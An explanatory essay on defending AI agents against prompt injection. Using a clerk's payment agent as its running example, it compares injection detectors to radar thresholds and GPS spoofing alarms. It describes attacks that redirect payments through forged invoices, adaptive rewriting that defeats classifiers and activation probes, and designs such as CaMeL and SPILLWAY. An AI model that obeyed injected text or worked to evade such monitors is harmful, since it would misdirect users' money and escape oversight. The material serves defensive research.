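The proof is sound, but it assumes that two such situations exist and that someone has settled which actions are appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say explicitly that it doesn't show such situations exist in every deployment. The two errors also need not be equally harmful, so the clerk's agent can set p to zero for payments to new accounts and accept some delays. The proof doesn't establish how often indistinguishable cases occur, so the "may" in the paper's title is justified.

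In both the thermometer example and the illusory attacks, the false situation produces the same observations as a true one, so no calculation on those observations can tell them apart. The remedy in both cases is to add an observation that the attacker cannot control. If the agent asks the department head about the refund and gets a trustworthy answer, the true and false requests no longer produce the same observations, so the proof does not apply to them.

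Each such check can settle only certain claims, and an attacker can keep inventing new ones. A bank record can show whether a payment left the account, and Michelle's sent mail can show whether she wrote a message, but neither shows whether a client has been waiting since Monday. Unless the agent can ask someone who would know, its developers have to choose whether it should risk accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

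## Can alarms keep up with attackers who adapt?

Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. An agent's developers face the same choice between accepting some false claims and rejecting some true ones.

### How a radar sets its threshold

A radar receiver picks up noise even when the sky is empty. The radar divides the distance it covers into short cells, measures the power in each, and reports a target wherever the power exceeds a threshold. For ordinary receiver noise, the chance that noise alone exceeds k times its own average is

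P = e⁻ᵏ

To limit false alarms to one cell in a million, k must be about 13.8. A radar that checks a million cells per sweep would then show about one false target in each sweep.

A fixed threshold stops working when the noise changes. If rain or a jammer doubles the noise, the same threshold is only 6.9 times the average noise, so the false-alarm probability P rises to 1 in 1,000 and the radar shows a thousand false targets per sweep.

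Radars avoid this with a method called constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. To test one cell, the radar averages the power in N neighbouring cells and multiplies the average by

α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 16 neighbouring cells and a false alarm rate of one in a million, α is about 22, which is higher than 13.8 because 16 cells give only a rough estimate of the noise. When the noise doubles, the threshold doubles too, so the false alarm rate stays the same.

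A jammer can exploit this too. Suppose it puts a false echo 160 times as strong as the noise into one of the 16 neighbouring cells. The average rises to about 11 times the noise and the threshold to 240 times, so the radar misses an aircraft whose echo is 100 times the noise. Some radars ignore the strongest neighbours when they calculate the average, which forces the jammer to create more false echoes.

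### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the pages an agent reads is hostile. A detector catches 95% of the hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million pages:

| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read | 100 | 999,900 |
| Pages flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about 1 in 106. Catching every hostile page would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless pages.

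Published detectors are often far from that. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports no successful attacks in its main tests and false alarm rates of 2.06% to 5.15%, or two to five of the 97 ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. If a detector flagged harmless pages at those rates, between 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 of its alarms would be right, even if it caught every attack. AgentSentry's false alarms do less harm than most, because it removes the suspicious content and lets the agent carry on.

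If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 10,094 flagged pages, it would flag about 90 hostile pages and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the final alarms would be right. This assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both react to the same kinds of wording.

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Decoys can swamp the people who review a military system's detections until they have to ignore the system, as Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research institute RAND. Someone could do the same to the clerk by sending hundreds of harmless emails that look like attacks.

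### False terrain warnings in the cockpit

Spoofing has already made pilots doubt one of their most important alarms. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and sounds a "pull up" alarm if a mountain lies ahead. The position usually comes from satellite navigation, so a spoofer can trigger the alarm when no mountain is near.

Since 2023, crews have reported false "pull up" warnings at cruising altitude, sometimes long after leaving the area where the spoofing took place. Pilots learn to climb steeply as soon as they hear this warning. At cruising altitude, an unnecessary climb can bring the aircraft close to other traffic. But a crew that gets used to ignoring the warning may also ignore a real one on approach to an airport surrounded by mountains.

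Some airlines have their crews switch off the part of the terrain warning system that uses a map to detect high ground ahead when they fly through areas affected by spoofing, and turn it back on before landing. An older part, which measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, keeps working, but it may warn too late if the ground rises steeply. European and American aviation regulators have issued safety bulletins that list false terrain warnings among the effects of spoofing and advise airlines to prepare crews for them.

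A pilot at 38,000 feet can dismiss a false terrain warning because no mountain is that high. The clerk often has no such way to rule out a false alarm about an email, and would have to investigate every alarm or start ignoring them.

### Filters that read the text

The simplest alarm for an agent is an injection classifier, usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each tool output before the agent reads it. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested two widely available classifiers on 284 attacks and 177 harmless texts in three languages.

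| Classifier | Language | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | English | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| | Kurdish | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| | Arabic | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | English | 1.1% | 0% |
| | Kurdish | 1.2% | 0% |
| | Arabic | 1.2% | 0% |

In Kurdish and Arabic, ProtectAI's classifier flagged harmless texts as often as attacks, so its alarms did not help distinguish them. Prompt Guard 2 avoided false alarms only because it flagged almost nothing. It had also performed little better than chance on the emails that falsely claimed permission.

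Filters can also remove material the agent needs. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two filters, ProtectAI's and PIGuard, reduced agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, even with no attacker present.

### Detectors that read the model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier used to detect signs of an attack in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. Ye and colleagues used a similar classifier to study role confusion. A probe needs little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Get my drift?* (2024) described an early version that compared a model's activations before and after the model read outside text.

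*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) says that Anthropic now runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Such a probe is usually a first filter that sends suspicious items to a slower model to check.

They also found a flaw in the standard test for probes, which compares the moment just after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same conversation. A classifier with no information about what the text said did almost as well on this test as real probes. It used only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the length of the text, and had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5.

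Kale and Vishwanath then tested probes on six open models with two harder kinds of harmless example. A "clean twin" was the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" was a harmless notice formatted like an attack. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. Training the probes on such examples cut these figures to 17% and 11%.

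In a simulated stream where 1% of tool outputs contained an attack, the standard probe triggered 315,000 second checks per million outputs, while the retrained one triggered 74,000. At one second per check, retraining would cut the checking time from 88 hours to 21.

The threshold matters as much as the training. Kale and Vishwanath also set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of normal traffic, much as a radar sets its threshold from the surrounding noise. At this stricter setting, the retrained probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 79%. Most of the improvement came from a better way of fitting the classifier.

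A threshold from one application may not suit another. A text filter caught 87% of successful attacks in an unfamiliar application when its threshold came from that application's own traffic, but only 38% when the threshold came from the applications used in training. However, attackers could manipulate a threshold based on local traffic, as they can with CFAR. Someone who sent enough suspicious-looking but harmless mail might raise the threshold before the real attack.

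It is also unclear what some detectors respond to. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods on two open models, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless controls. On one model, a probe called PIShield scored 0.898 for attacks that failed but 0.637 for attacks that succeeded. A method that tracks whether the model's attention moves away from the user's request showed the reverse, scoring 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. A detector can therefore get a good overall score mainly by spotting attacks that the model would have ignored.

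### Decoy tools and credentials

Rassul and Rashid's own system, AgentShield, ignores the text and watches what the agent does. It checks every tool call before the tool runs, using three layers:

- decoy tools with names such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", which no ordinary task needs and which do nothing when called;
- fake passwords and keys, which should never appear in an outgoing call;
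- lists of approved values, such as the account numbers to which the agent may send money.

The AgentShield tests included 512 attacks against each of four models. AgentShield raised an alarm in only 25.8% to 36.5% of runs, but most of the attacks failed anyway. It caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed and all 125 that GPT-5-mini obeyed. The GPT-5-mini figure needs some caution. The paper also reports that none of 512 attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-5-mini, so the two counts must define success differently.

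AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 runs of ordinary tasks, although Rassul and Rashid tested this on only one model. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. The result also depends on having complete lists of approved values. If the clerk asked the agent to pay a new supplier, AgentShield would flag the payment until somebody added the supplier's account to the list.

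Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks meant to evade AgentShield, some of which assumed the attacker knew everything about it. In 1,728 runs, seven attacks succeeded without setting off an alarm, all on open models. Five got through because Llama 3.3 added spaces to bank account numbers, which made an exact comparison fail. The other two hid stolen credentials in a field that AgentShield did not check. Both gaps are easy to fix. When attacks warned agents that decoy tools were traps, the agents still called the decoys 87 times.

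No attacker rewrote these attacks after seeing them fail, so this was a fairly easy test. AgentShield also can't detect an attack that uses only approved tools, recipients and values. It would let the agent pay Harlow Print's inflated bill, because the money would go to the usual account.

### What happens when attackers adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could revise their attempts. The defences targeted either prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

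Alarms did no better than other defences. An automated search with access to each detector's score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three injection classifiers and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Another detector, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with that information.

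In a competition with over 500 human participants, they collectively beat every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search beat 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

An attacker needs much less help than that search had. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrote each attack for just six rounds, with only the attack's success rate as feedback. This is realistic because a thief can count the payments that arrive without knowing which defence stopped the others. Rewriting raised the success rate from zero to 28.0% against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by the PIGuard filter, and from zero to 4.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same filter.

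These results depended on how much the user's request specified. With the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, the attacker could present the harmful action as ordinary data, so the filter had little to detect.

Attackers can also adapt to alarms that read a model's activations. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports on a probe set to a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught every ordinary attack, but only 48% after an attacker with full access to the model optimised the text against the probe. The optimised text barely affected a separate text classifier, whose catch rate fell from 62.5% to 60%. Combining the two kinds of detector may therefore help until the attacker optimises against both.

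Newer agents remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a group of AI agents shared notes as they searched for attacks and found some that worked on frontier models. In the earlier *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code checked each answer before it went out, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That kind of filter can look for a known secret, but the clerk's software doesn't know in advance which false account number to look for.

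Another approach has no alarm for the attacker to evade. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) applies a change of fixed strength to the model's activations whenever the model reads a tool output, to weaken its tendency to treat the text as an instruction. Russinovich found that some blandly worded attacks still got past this fixed change. The method cut the success rate of AutoDojo's adaptive attacker from 67% to 17.5% on one open model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. It was less effective when the attacker only changed a value in a legitimate call, which is all a thief needs to do to redirect the clerk's payment.

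### How much repetition helps

The repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 showed that small chances of success add up over many tries. At 0.5% per try, about that model's rate in the 2026 competition, 100 independent tries would give a 39% chance of at least one success, and 500 would give 92%.

Real tries are not independent, because sending the same text to the same agent will often produce the same result, and some situations may be impossible to exploit. Suppose the attack works half the time in 1% of situations and never works in the other 99%, which gives the same 0.5% average. Then an attacker who made 100 tries in one randomly chosen situation would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding even once.

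Learning from failed attempts, by contrast, raises the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the first try has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next try's chance by half a percentage point. The chance of at least one success in twenty tries would then be 66%, compared with 10% if the attacker learned nothing.

An alarm can change these odds if somebody acts on it. Suppose each try has a 0.5% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 10% chance of causing an alarm, and that the first alarm ends the campaign. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

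0.5 / (0.5 + 10) ≈ 4.8%

however many tries the attacker had planned. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) scores alarms in a similar way, and counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm. But if the attacker can return from a new email address after each alarm, the odds soon go back to those of repeated tries.

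### The jammer's risk and the web attacker's

A jammer can't easily return under a new identity, because it has to transmit, and *Electronic and Information Warfare* notes that transmitting makes it a target. Defenders can compare when its signal reaches two receivers. If the signal reaches one receiver a microsecond before the other, the jammer is 300 metres closer to the first, and a third receiver usually narrows its position to one place. Transmitting for more than a second or so may be enough to reveal that position, and some missiles home in on radio transmitters.

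Jamming also interferes with the attacker's own equipment. A jammer on an aircraft blocks the receivers that warn of approaching missiles, so it has to stop transmitting at random moments to let them work. Cheap jammers have a short range. By 2020, a GPS jammer cost less than $100 and typically worked over 5 to 10 metres, which is enough for a truck driver to evade a road toll.

Someone who attacks the clerk's agent can be in another country and use a free email account. Suppose each attempt costs 10 pence and has a 0.5% chance of redirecting a £9,000 payment. The attacker would need 200 attempts on average, which would cost £20.

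The attacker can also practise first. Someone building a radar jammer rarely gets to test it on the enemy's radar, but anyone can rent the commercial model that the clerk's agent uses and try thousands of emails on it. The clerk's company would see only the final version, so it would have few failed attacks to help it improve its alarms. If the attacker doesn't know which model the company uses, practising on a substitute may be good enough. In a RAND experiment with a small image classifier, attacks designed with full knowledge of the system cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. Attacks developed on a substitute, without knowledge of the system's design or training data, still cut it to 18%.

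The web attacker does take some risks. The stolen money has to go to an account, which a bank can freeze and the police can trace. A company that sells access to a model may also notice a customer who repeatedly tests attacks on it, although an attacker can avoid this by running an open model on their own computer.

### Does sharing intelligence help?

Armed forces collect information about enemy transmitters in peace and war. They keep databases of which stations use which frequencies, and can often recognise an individual transmitter by small quirks, such as how its signal behaves as it switches on. Companies that run agents could similarly share reports of the attacks they see. Security firms already publish some, including the fake invoices with hidden instructions they found in October 2026.

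Sharing works only if people can combine what they know. In Iraq after 2003, coalition forces tried to jam the radio signals that set off roadside bombs. They monitored the more than 80,000 radio frequencies in use with 300 databases, many of which could not exchange data. The jamming became more effective after hundreds of naval specialists arrived to coordinate it.

The share of bombs triggered by radio then fell from 70% to 10%, but casualties did not fall, because the bomb makers switched to wires, pressure plates and other triggers. People who attack agents can switch even more easily, since a language model can reword a known attack in seconds. It is probably more useful to share details that are harder for criminals to replace, especially the bank accounts that receive stolen money. The clerk's software could check every new account number against a shared list of those accounts, however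 convincing the email was.

Acting on intelligence can also reveal it. *Electronic and Information Warfare* warns that if you jam only the messages you can't read, the enemy can work out which ones you can. Similarly, if a company's system rejects every email it recognises as an attack, the sender learns which versions to abandon. Quarantining the email without notifying the sender reveals less.

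Zhang and colleagues at RAND argue that the main lesson of electronic warfare in the Second World War was the importance of speed in noticing that the enemy had defeated a system, withdrawing it and replacing it. For AI systems, they estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. How long it takes to notice an attack depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alarms. If one company notices quickly and tells the others, they may be able to block the attack before it reaches them. The first company attacked still has to limit the damage without such a warning.

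## How can an agent limit the harm when it is deceived?

Airline crews often get no clear warning of spoofing either, so they prepare for it before they reach an affected area. They have other ways of finding their position, and they know roughly how inaccurate each one can be. The clerk's agent needs a similar fallback for when it can't trust what it reads. It also needs limits on its actions that apply even when nobody has noticed the deception.

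### Flying without the satellites

When an airliner's flight management computer loses the satellite signal, it uses inertial sensors to estimate the aircraft's position from the last known one, according to the international pilots' federation's briefing *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (IFALPA, 2025). It corrects that estimate with ground radio beacons when they are in range.

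A spoofed signal keeps arriving, so the crew have to disconnect GPS from the aircraft's systems themselves. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to start preparing about 45 minutes before they reach a known spoofing area. It also advises them to stop the flight management computer from using GPS, set the aircraft's clock to run independently, and ask air traffic control to confirm their position if they are in doubt. The workgroup was led by OPSGROUP and had 950 participants from across the aviation industry (OPSGROUP, 2024).

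Inertial sensors typically drift by 1 to 2 nautical miles per hour, according to Pilotfriend's *Chapter 1. Navigation Aids*. US rules published by the FAA (2014) require drift to stay within 2 nautical miles per hour on 95% of flights lasting up to ten hours. At that limit, an aircraft could be 6 nautical miles (11 kilometres) from its calculated position after three hours.

Everyone nearby then needs wider margins. Over the North Atlantic, aircraft with working satellite navigation and data links can fly side by side as little as 23 nautical miles apart. Controllers can't use that spacing for an aircraft that has lost them, and often send it to a lower altitude, where it burns more fuel. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), advises airlines to allow for longer approaches when they plan fuel and asks authorities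 to keep ground beacons running.

The fallback can fail if the false position affects it. Some flight computers give priority to satellite data even when the inertial sensors and beacons are right. Others use their current position to determine which beacons are nearby, so a computer with a false position may reject a genuine beacon as too far away. The clerk would make a similar mistake by calling the phone number printed on an invoice to check whether the invoice is genuine.

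### Why trust is slow to return

A crew can stop using GPS after a single serious disagreement between instruments. If GPS was actually fine, they lose some accuracy for a while. Before using it again, they need to know that the spoofing has ended and that the receiver has not stored any false data, which is much harder to establish.

The workgroup suggests waiting for about ten minutes of normal readings before relying on the receiver again. Even then, false satellite orbits may remain in its memory and cause errors later in the flight. In most cases, only a hard reset guarantees that the receiver is sound. According to an ICAO working paper, recovery can take more than 30 minutes, and a false time can persist after the spoofing stops. The workgroup therefore advises crews to avoid landing approaches that depend on GPS, even if the receiver seems to have recovered.

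As the inertial estimate drifts, it also becomes less useful for checking the satellites. After three hours of drift at the permitted limit, it could not be used to detect a false position 5 kilometres from the true one. Psiaki and Humphreys singled out recovery after an attack as needing more research.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

An agent has no inertial sensors, but it has some information that outsiders can't write, starting with the user's request. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, plans the whole task from that request before the agent reads anything else. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

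1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps of the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves understanding outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the values it was asked for, such as a name or an amount.
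4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels. The policy is a small program that either allows the call or denies it.

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden command to forward the company's mail to a stranger. The quarantined model reads the command but can't send mail. The planning model never sees the command, so the program doesn't gain a forwarding step. *SPA* (2026) extends this kind of design to agents that keep working across several requests. Its quarantined model has no memory of the plan and must answer in a fixed format.

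The quarantined model can still return a wrong value. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that a fixed plan guarantees that only the planned calls run, but not that the data passed to them is sound. The labels and policies are meant to handle the data.

### A payment whose account number came from an email

When the clerk asks the agent to pay Harlow Print's invoice, the planning model might write this program:

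```
email = find_email("Harlow Print invoice")
bill = extract(email, "account number and amount")
send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The interpreter would label the values as follows.

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Harlow Print invoice" | The clerk's request | Trusted |
| email | The mailbox | Untrusted |
| bill.account | The quarantined model's reading of the email | Untrusted |
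| bill.amount | The quarantined model's reading of the email | Untrusted |

Extracting the account number doesn't make it trustworthy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a recipient's address keeps its untrusted label after the quarantined model extracts it from an email.

Deciding whether a value may influence an action on the basis of its origin is called information-flow control. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule for payments, in which "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source:

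send_money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)

Here both values are tainted, so the policy denies the payment. It would deny it even if the account number were correct, because it checks only where the number came from.

The planner could instead take the account number from the supplier database, which the company might choose to trust. The amount would still come from the invoice, so the rule would still deny the payment. The company could have the clerk type the amount, or calculate it from the agreed price and its own record of leaflets received, which would also expose the inflated bill. It could also relax the rule to accept invoice amounts up to a limit, but it would then pay inflated bills below that limit.

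Labels can also fail to record an email's influence. Suppose the plan is to pay Harlow Print if an email says the leaflets have arrived. The account number and amount come from trusted records, so neither is tainted, but whoever wrote the email decides whether the payment happens. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that labels are not enough for every plan if they follow only data. CaMeL's strict mode also labels whatever depends on such a condition, so it would treat this payment as tainted.

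Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks some rules before the program runs. If it finds a sequence of steps that would break a rule, it prompts the planning model for a new plan, including a description of the problem. This avoids starting a task that would fail at the last step. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

### Fixed plans and narrow permissions

Fixing the steps in advance works best when the user knows what they are. It suits the clerk's payment, but not a request to "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the right steps depend on the emails. A more detailed plan gives an attacker less to influence, but leaves the agent less able to respond to what it finds.

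A simpler approach is to let the agent choose its steps but limit what each tool can do. For example, the payment tool might accept only accounts in the supplier database. *SPILLWAY*, by Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), applies this idea to recipients without a separate plan for each task. It allows an email or payment if the user named the recipient, or if a read-only tool returned the recipient in a dedicated field, such as an email's sender field. The software reads the field before converting the record to text for the model, so a forged sender in the body of an email doesn't count.

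SPILLWAY also deletes text that resembles an injected instruction, including claims that a payee's account has changed. A second model can restore some payments that the rules blocked, but not if the account number appeared in the deleted text. When Lim and colleagues switched off the deletion, and with it this restriction, the second model approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had said to pay the bill.

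No attack succeeded against SPILLWAY in the main test, which covered three models and four task groups from AgentDojo. On one small model, SPILLWAY added less than one model call per ordinary task, compared with 2.2 to 13.6 for three other defences. In a separate comparison on seven task groups, it completed more tasks than ROPE, which checks whether the user chose the source of each value.

These results call for some caution because the three models were small or old, and one of the deletion rules matches the benchmark's own attack template. SPILLWAY also relies on attackers being unable to write to its trusted fields. If suppliers can change their own bank details through a web form, a thief with a stolen supplier login could enter a false account number in one of those fields, and SPILLWAY would treat it as genuine. Like ROPE, SPILLWAY doesn't stop an agent from sending harmful content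 to a legitimate recipient.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer without detailed policies can limit the combination of powers that an agent has. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

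An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The clerk's agent needs all three because it reads outsiders' emails, has access to the company's accounts and sends money. The company could have the agent prepare payments for the clerk to send, so that the agent no longer sends money itself. Or it could let the agent read only the company's own records instead of outsiders' emails, but then the agent couldn't read invoices.

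Splitting the job between two sessions isn't enough. If one session reads the invoice and a second pays it, the first passes the false account number to the second. The second session has then received untrustworthy input, even though it never opened an email.

An agent can safely change its powers partway through a session if the change is one-way. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web without access to private data. It then gains access to internal systems but loses the ability to communicate, so a malicious page it read earlier can't make it send private data out.

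The rule is easy to apply, but Meta reports no measurements of how well it works or how many tasks it prevents. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer.

### Defended agents and data injection

Choi and colleagues tested several of these designs on the same GPT-5.2 agent. Instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts with any of the defences, but the agent resisted nearly all of it even without one. Data injection, in which the agent mistakes an attacker's text for trusted data, was a much harder test.

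| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Asks a model whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps in advance | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planning and reading models | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Adds labels and policies | 23.1% |
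| Progent | Restricts tools and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also labels steps that depend on untrusted data | 0% |

A fixed plan didn't help much because the attacks didn't need to change it. The clerk's plan already has a step that pays Harlow Print, so the attacker only has to supply the account number. Separating the two models does not prevent this either. If the quarantined model mistakes a forged record for a real one, it returns the attacker's value, and the interpreter passes it to the next tool.

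The labels should have caught such values in CaMeL's normal mode, but Choi and colleagues found a software bug that removed the untrusted label from values when the quarantined model extracted them from a tool output. The policies then treated those values as safe. The 23.1% therefore shows how much depends on correct labelling, but it is weak evidence of how well the normal mode would work without the bug.

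Progent stopped an attack only when one of its rules covered the value the attacker had changed. A rule allowing the agent to pay suppliers would not stop a payment to the wrong account, but a rule listing each supplier's account would. Somebody has to write these rules for every tool and keep them up to date. Language models can draft them, but Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate such detailed rules accurately.

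Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, and it needed suitable policies. Choi and colleagues had to extend the existing ones to cover the agent's final answer as well as its actions, because a forged transaction could otherwise have led the agent to give the clerk a wrong total without making any payment.

Without an attack, the undefended agent completed 86.5% of its ordinary tasks (about 83 of 96), but only 36.5% (about 35) with CaMeL's strict mode. With Progent, it completed 81.4%, but Progent let through more than a fifth of the attacks. A company could reasonably use strict labels for payments and looser controls for searching and summarising, since a refused payment does less harm than a stolen one.

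### What the user sees before approving

Many designs leave the hardest decisions to the user. This works only if the user knows something the agent doesn't. The approval screens in Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents gave no protection, because they repeated the deceived agent's reasoning.

A second model may not give a better explanation. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 data injections and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the forged data in only one of those 14 cases. In the other 13 it gave unrelated reasons, which could lead a reviewer to investigate the wrong thing, find nothing and approve the action.

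Ordinary software can fill in the screen from its own records instead. For a payment to a false account, the clerk might see either of these messages:

| Message written by the deceived agent | Message assembled by software |
|---|---|
| Pay £900 to Harlow Print's new account, as confirmed by the finance director. | Pay £900 to the account ending 4471. The number came from the body of an outside email. The account on file ends 2093. The company has never paid the new account. |

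The second message gives the clerk a good reason to phone Harlow Print. The message depends on accurate labels, so a bug like the one in CaMeL could make it misleading too.

The number of requests also matters because, as Meta cautions, a user may blindly confirm a warning. If the agent asks about all 40 payments on a busy day, the clerk will probably start approving them out of habit. It would be better to ask only about new accounts and unusually large amounts.

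Some limits should hold whatever the user or the agent believes. OpenAI advises businesses that permission controls must work even when an agent is mistaken. For example, a bank's software can block any transfer above £5,000 until a second employee approves it, and a deceived agent can't override the block.

### What an agent can fall back on

When an agent finds a contradiction or an alarm goes off, it can switch to a more cautious mode. The main options differ in what they leave exposed.

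| Fallback | What the clerk's agent would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Report the invoice but pay nothing | The report may be false |
| Reversible steps | Save the payment as a draft | The clerk may send the draft without checking it |
| Lower limits | Pay at most £500 a day to a new account | A patient thief may take several small payments |
| Delay | Hold the payment for two days | Nobody may use the time to check |
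| Separate channel | Ask the clerk to phone the supplier on a number already on file | The person who answers may be dishonest |

Lower payment limits are the closest match to the wider spacing between aircraft. If the limit were £500 a day, a thief would need 18 days to take £9,000, which would give the company and the real supplier time to notice.

An agent in read-only mode can still leak a secret just by opening a web page, if the address it requests contains the secret and the attacker owns the site. One of Meta's examples deals with this by not letting the agent visit addresses it has made up itself.

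A refusal also doesn't have to end the task. *AgentVisor*, by Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses a second model, which isn't shown the outside text, to check each tool call. If a call fails the check, the agent is told why and gets one chance to correct it. This reduced attack success to 0.65% and lowered task completion by only 1.45% on average. But Ying and colleagues tested only handwritten attacks, and AgentVisor runs the corrected call without checking it again. A second check would be well worth the extra time for payments.

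Some tasks have no good fallback. Nobody can recall a secret once an agent has sent it to a stranger, so a control that acts afterwards is useless. If the task is to answer a question from web pages, read-only mode offers no protection, because the answer itself may do the harm. Delay can also be dangerous. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that disconnects a company's computers when it detects an intruder. Waiting for approval may let a real intruder get further into the network, but acting at once on a false report could shut down an important machine. An agent working in the background overnight may also have nobody to ask for approval.

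For tasks like these, the developer has to accept the risk, narrow the task or leave it to a person. An independent source of information may provide a fallback where there was none, as inertial sensors do for an aircraft, but somebody has to install it before the attack.

The agent also needs a way to recover after being deceived. Even after the fraudulent email is deleted, the false account number may remain in the agent's notes, much as false orbits remain in a receiver. Starting a new session clears the context but not the saved notes. If each note is labeled with its source, software can find and remove everything that came from the email. Without labels, the company would have to check or discard every note the agent has saved since the email arrived.
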